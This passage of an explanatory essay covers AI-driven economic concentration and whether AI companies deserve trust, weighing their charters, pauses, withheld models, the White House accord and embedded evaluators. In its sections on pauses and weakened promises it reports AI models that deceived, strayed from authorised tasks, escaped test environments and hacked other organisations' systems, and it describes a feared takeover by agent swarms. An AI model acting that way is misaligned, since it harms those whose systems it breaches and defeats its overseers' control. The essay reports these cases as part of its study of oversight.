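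If a machine makes half as many extra copies of itself, its advantage halves but its chance of detection falls to a quarter. Any check, however accurate, will therefore miss some machine that makes only slightly too many copies. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The proof doesn't establish how long this would take. In the example, the fastest-growing faulty line would need about 140 rounds to double. With a check ten times as accurate, it would need about 14,000 rounds, giving people much more time to notice. In the model, people also can't rewrite the software, whereas AI developers can retrain a system or go back to an earlier version. Buyers who pooled the counts from thousands of machines with the same software could detect a bias too small to see in one. So the model is better evidence that prices can't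 do this job alone than that people will end up with nothing.

### When a few people own the machines

If people do keep control of the machines, much depends on which people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past. Capital such as hammers needed workers to use it, so when the rich accumulated more, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would end this check on inequality. Capital's share of income, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%.

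Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and many others have little besides a house, which wouldn't earn much from automation. Once nearly all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

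Human owners would still spend, but those who spent least would own a larger share every year, just as the reinvested fortune came to make up most of two people's combined wealth. Some owners might not be people. American charitable foundations, for example, generally have to spend only 5% of their assets a year, so if their investments earned 30%, they would grow by more than 20% a year. A foundation that always put growth first would come fairly close to Alexander's economy without customers.

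Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on capital that takes a larger share from the very rich. In one respect it would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners could move their capital abroad much faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. With returns of 5% a year, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade. With returns of 100%, it would take a year. So the tax would require an international agreement, and a country that refused to join might attract enough capital to outgrow all the others.

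Governments could also own some of the capital. If the town's government held half the shares and paid out the dividends equally, everyone in the last column would get another $450,000, and the 90 people without shares of their own would again receive about half the town's income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess public investment funds of this kind, along with taxes on robots and computing power and "windfall clauses", which commit a company to share exceptionally large profits. They compare taxing self-sufficient AI systems to harvesting, because taking too much too early leaves less to take later. The right tax rate therefore depends on how patient people are.

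### Governments that don't need taxpayers

The dividends would reach people only as long as the government chose to pay them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that it would keep paying. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their power. A state that builds good schools gets the cost back in taxes from better-paid workers. If AI supplied the revenue, parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

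Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil and minerals, many of which neglect their people, but there are large exceptions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended much on his people's taxes, so something else must explain the difference. Drago and Laine quote political scientists who emphasise how rulers judge the threats to their own survival.

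Norway is more encouraging. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and still provides generous public services. But the country was a democracy long before it found oil, and most of the government's revenue comes from elsewhere.

Votes don't legally depend on wages, and Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without human labour. People can have power because they are needed to produce things, or because they could do serious damage if ignored. Power of the second kind might be spread widely even if the first kind disappeared, though they admit that a society would have to arrange this deliberately. They compare it to exercise, which people used to get through work and now go to the gym for.

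Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation would weaken a check on both companies and governments. Employees can refuse to help a company do harm, and soldiers, police and officials can refuse to help a government that ignores an election. Redistribution could even make people more vulnerable, because someone who lives on a government payment takes a large risk by opposing the government. Taxes and dividends can keep the economy working for people, but people then depend heavily on the state remaining accountable to them.

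### Work when machines do everything better

People would need less protection from the state if they could still earn a living. Thompson's suggestion that a superintelligent AI might leave mining to humans relied on comparative advantage, which could also apply to ordinary jobs. Suppose a robot can write 1,000 reports or serve 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write 10 reports or serve 10 meals. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for every meal it serves, while the person gives up only one. If robots are scarce, they should write the reports and leave the meals to people.

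This argument shows that people could have something useful to do, but not that it would pay well. If anyone can rent another robot for $5 an hour, and it serves 100 meals in that hour, each meal costs 5 cents to serve. A person who serves 10 meals an hour then can't charge more than 50 cents an hour.

People might do better in work that customers want a human to do, such as singing at a concert. A follow-up to Trammell and Patel's essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows that even a mild taste for such work could be enough. It supposes that a person's satisfaction is

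10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods, L is the amount of human work, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points and human work at most 1. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit brings, which falls quickly for machine-made goods as they become plentiful. If L stays at 1, human work receives 9% of all spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

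Forethought still expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero eventually. Natural beaches and patented inventions will also stay scarce, and they will compete with human work for people's money. Armies and lawyers can use almost any amount of machine output, because each side wants more than its opponent has. Enjoying human work also takes time, so a concert becomes less attractive if machines can provide a much better way to spend the evening. The wages of everyone in American arts, entertainment and recreation currently come to less than 0.6% of GDP. But pay needn't fall when labour's share does, as the last column of the town's table shows.

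### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

There is little sign so far that AI has made most workers unnecessary. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force, since people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. The figures don't show whether AI influenced their decision to leave.

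Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count leaves out jobs that companies cut by not hiring or not replacing people who left, and it may include layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. The reasons companies give also change quickly. In a separate count, they attributed a record 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would suggest, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

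National averages can hide larger effects on particular groups. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment about 19% lower than expected among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Layoffs may also increase later. Goldman thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers and that companies usually save such layoffs for a recession (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Even then, most people would still earn wages, so the change would be far smaller than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

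For their argument, labour's share of income and consumers' share of spending would be better warning signs than unemployment. Everyone in the imaginary town has a job in all three columns, including the two in which the non-owners' share of income falls to 9%. American hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so real wages fell slightly, but a single year doesn't establish a trend. Annual US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP, which is still small compared with the roughly 70% that consumers spend.

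## What it means to trust the companies, and how they have behaved

People who lived on dividends or government payments instead of wages would depend heavily on whoever controlled the AI. Everyone already depends on a handful of companies to develop it safely. Whether it is reasonable to trust those companies depends on how they have behaved and on the kind of trust, because the same behaviour can justify one kind and not another.

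### Good will, self-interest and promises

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have told the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he wasn't walking for their benefit. Baier held that trusting someone means depending on their good will, which gives them the power to do harm. She also proposed a test, under which trust is unhealthy if one side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of that reliance. A company fails this test if it counts on the public not knowing how often its models misbehave.

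The political scientist Russell Hardin thought trust did not require good will. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that we usually trust people who have their own reasons to take our interests seriously, often because they want to keep dealing with us. He used a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an officer secretly lends army money to a merchant called Trifonov, who always returns it with a present. When the officer is about to lose his post, he asks for the last loan back, and Trifonov, who no longer expects more loans, denies ever having received any money. An AI company that behaves well because it needs customers and skilled staff could change in the same way once its machines had replaced many of them.

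Another philosopher, Katherine Hawley, argued in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. On this view, a company that never promised to delay a dangerous model may be reckless if it releases one, but it hasn't betrayed anyone's trust. Hawley was later more doubtful that the distinction between trust and reliance matters as much for organisations as for people.

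People can also rely on somebody without any of this when a third party is watching. A lender may accept a stranger's accounts because an auditor has checked them and a court can punish fraud, but the lender then has to trust the auditor and the court.

A market has no will and makes no promises, so nobody can trust it in Baier's or Hawley's sense. People can only rely on it, based on what its buyers and sellers gain and who polices them. A company can be trustworthy in Hawley's sense because it can make promises and keep or break them. Any good will has to come from the people who run it, and they can leave or lose a vote.

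### Charters meant to limit profit

A company can try to make its promises last by writing them into its legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that limited its first investors to 100 times their money and gave the nonprofit the rest. In October 2025 OpenAI turned this company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove directors.

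The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, let the change go ahead on conditions. When directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the release of a model. OpenAI therefore abandoned a promise about money but accepted a clearer rule about safety. However, the Foundation now has a large financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking new funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the Foundation's 26% stake worth about $364 billion.

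Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it for betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the case did little to settle whether he was right. The attorneys general had obtained more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk did in court.

Formal control can also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company's value depended on its staff, and nearly all of them threatened to leave, many for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days.

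Anthropic's structure gives investors less influence. Fortune described it in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* when the company filed to go public in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose this control if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

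This protects Anthropic from the "amoral drift" that worried Hart and Zingales, because a buyer who cares only about profit can't take over by paying shareholders slightly more. It also means that if the founders go too fast, hardly anyone except the trustees can stop them. The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

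The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and they can do so without losing their votes. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares and is considering a delay that would cut the company's value by a tenth. Before the gift, the delay would cost her $1 billion. Afterwards it would cost her $200 million, and the charities that received her shares would lose the other $800 million if they still held them. The gift gives her less reason to put her own wealth first, but she may still want a high share price for the sake of the charities.

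### Pauses and withheld models

Restraint that costs a company money is better evidence of trustworthiness than an untested charter. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic was responding to a real danger, though one that may have been easy to overstate.

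The general public waited about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up some sales in the meantime, but it got a lot of publicity and close relationships with the organisations that had early access.

OpenAI's restraint mostly followed failures. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised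 tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up about a month of sales and whatever it had spent on the shelved model, but it also had a commercial reason not to release a model that would deceive its users.

Anthropic's latest delay is more unusual because no accident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main aims were to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft and to improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier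 model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. On Hawley's account, that matters because Anthropic could end them next month without breaking its word.

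The delay doesn't seem to have cost shareholders anything so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 8% on the news in early trading, to $98.85, even as people in AI safety grew more critical of the company. The gain was worth roughly $130 billion. Investors may have been rewarding caution, as supporters of market discipline would hope. They may also have inferred that the next model was impressive, or that a law written along Amodei's lines would suit Anthropic. The rise fits all three explanations, so it can't show that investors will pay for safety.

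The Chinese company Moonshot instead showed restraint by removing material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights in November and could then no longer withdraw the model or stop others from retraining it on the missing material.

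### Promises that the companies weakened

Anthropic promised in 2023 that it wouldn't train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while others raced ahead. The same reasoning led both companies in the game of Alder and Birch to go fast. The six-week delay nine months later is partly evidence against that reasoning, since Anthropic did slow down without waiting for its rivals. But outsiders could no longer demand a pause, as they could have under the 2023 promise.

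OpenAI had already reserved the right, in its April 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework*, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Such a condition makes a promise much weaker when there are several rivals. If each of five rivals independently has a 20% chance of releasing a model without proper safeguards in a given year, there is a 67% chance that at least one will do so that year, in which case the exception could apply.

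Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments. They disagreed partly because the commitment was vague about when a company had to publish.

The most serious accusation is against OpenAI. According to a New York Times report of September 2026, which Basu recounts, its leaders dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, and some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, management didn't listen to staff who saw the danger, much as it had overruled staff about ChatGPT's flattery.

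Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The incidents count against Anthropic's competence, but disclosing them is a small point in its favour by Baier's test, because the disclosure gave the public a reason to trust the company less.

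### The proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had shown what more capable misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, infecting computers and controlling them as a network.

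He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would finally seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on other companies and governments agreeing.

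Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on pacing. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed. The three executives' support committed them to nothing, since each could wait for an agreement that might never come. It could still have been sincere, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even companies that care only about profit prefer mutual restraint when the danger is large enough.

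The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, and accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Karpf argued that this concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf thought every proposal in Amodei's essay benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that the company would revise the proposals if they got in its way. He wanted the government to enforce existing law and hold companies liable for harm, instead of letting the industry design its own rules.

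Amodei replied to this kind of suspicion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that Anthropic exists to start a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. But he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

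The mechanism is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can choose among employers who badly want them. It works for practices that recruits can see and care about. It would weaken as AI took over research. So far, the main evidence for it is Amodei's own account.

*Part 2* weakens Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. It outlines a law under which the government, or testers it licenses, could block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, so the company is asking for a much longer legal requirement than it has been willing to adopt alone. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small competitors. Anthropic had already called for binding audits in June,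 according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### The White House accord and the antitrust suit

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
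- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one before. But the accord has no penalties and adds no legal requirements. It does leave room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Gan's model implies that the accord won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

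The accord gives the public something to trust the companies to do, in Hawley's sense of trust, and grounds for complaint if they don't do it. Its enforcers are the same people who would have restrained a company without it, such as the company's customers, staff and board.

A stricter agreement among the companies might be illegal. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to slow down by publicly supporting the idea, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, but Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed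 guidance from regulators.

The subscribers' suspicion is plausible. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers usually get less for their money, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A safety pact and a cartel can begin with the same public statements. Companies in a safety pact would then limit dangerous research, let outsiders check it and keep competing on price, while a cartel would gain most by doing the reverse. Eleven days after the suit, the companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly to set safety standards. Unless outsiders can see what they discuss, the public will have to guess whether they are cooperating on safety or acting as a cartel.

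### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic carried out its promise about evaluators by giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

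Karpf had criticised the idea before either company published its terms. He argued that bank examiners are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that could gain $320,000 a year by taking such a job, and might hesitate to offend a future employer. He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

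The comparison doesn't fit METR exactly, because METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But Mills describes a wider "trust gap" that comes from evaluators' close ties to the industry and the investors and funders they share with it. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

The terms Anthropic published address part of this. An evaluator who can publish without the company's approval can embarrass it, and can tell rivals whether it is really pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such information makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. But METR's staff can't stop a training run, so their reports will protect the public only if somebody with more power reads them and acts. Six people also can't follow everything a company's employees and AI agents do, so they have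 to choose what to examine, and they may depend on the company's staff to know where to look.

Governments also see some models before release. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026 to review a framework under which the companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The framework includes a classified threshold, so the public may find it hard to tell whether a company failed to submit a model it should have.

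### The same record under two readings

Nearly every episode makes sense both for a company that cares about safety and for one that cares only about profit.

| Episode | If the company cares about safety | If it cares only about profit | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | It gives defenders time to fix flaws | It gets publicity and important customers | Whether it also holds back a model that nobody would hear about |
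| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It won't release a deceptive model | It avoids lawsuits and a bad product | Whether it shelves a model that customers love |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | It wants better security first | It pleases regulators at little cost | Whether it extends the delay after a rival overtakes it |
| Executives support a common pace | They want to escape a dangerous race | They want to protect their lead | Whether they accept limits that let rivals catch up |
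| Companies admit evaluators | They want outsiders to find mistakes | They hope to avoid stricter laws | Whether they keep the evaluators after a damaging report |

An episode is informative about whether a company is sincere or purely self-interested only if one kind of company would be much more likely than the other to act that way. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely. If 80% of sincere companies and 60% of self-interested ones would announce a six-week delay, seeing one should raise her confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to just 57%. If the company instead gave up its lead for a year, which 50% of sincere companies but only 5% of self-interested ones would do, her confidence should rise to 91%. No leading company has done anything like that yet.

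Evidence about individuals can be stronger. As Alexander showed, some executives feared AI long before they had anything to sell. But he also quotes a New Yorker story that suggests less noble motives at OpenAI. In 2017 its policy adviser, Page Hedley, suggested ways for AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, the executive Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

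Most of these people probably have mixed motives. On the day of the accord, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. He may have meant it, and OpenAI may also have been able to afford the delay easily. Outsiders need to know what the company will do when safety and profit conflict sharply and nobody is watching. The record includes weeks of public restraint, but also promises that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened because of their rivals. This gives outsiders some reason to rely on the companies to make small sacrifices, but very little reason to rely on them to make large ones.

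### Whether governments deserve more trust

Distrust of companies supports public control only if governments would do better. American policy has changed direction quickly. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and his plan that July treated AI as a race, mainly with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. By May 2026 the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The change may have been a sensible response to models like Mythos. In September, though, Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and was again promising not to slow AI down.

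The government has also used its power in ways that are hard to check, and that critics would have called unaccountable in a company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and let it restore them on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare called this a licensing system in practice, although the president's order had disclaimed one. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework.

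Governments can punish companies for restraint as well as for carelessness. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If a government laboratory had built the models, no separate company could have refused.

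Public ownership doesn't prevent concealment either. In 1983, tests at a power station in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods to shut down a reactor could briefly raise its power. The Soviet state controlled the designers, the power stations and the regulator, but the operators at Chernobyl, which had the same type of reactor, didn't learn how dangerous this was until one of its reactors exploded in 1986.

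There are still good reasons to involve governments. A company answers to its owners, while an elected government answers, however imperfectly, to people who own no shares and would suffer in a catastrophe. Only a government can compel every company to follow the same rule, which matters because each has said that its restraint depends on its rivals. People who distrust the federal government can also support splitting regulation between it and the states. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, so a state could still act if the federal government sided with the industry.

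It also helps to separate the people who build a technology from the people who can stop it. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it couldn't do both jobs honestly, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate commission. A government that raced China with its own AI laboratory would again be both promoting and regulating a technology. If companies build the models and a public body that gains nothing from their release can block them, neither side has to be especially virtuous. But the public body needs staff who understand the models and don't hope to work for the companies soon.
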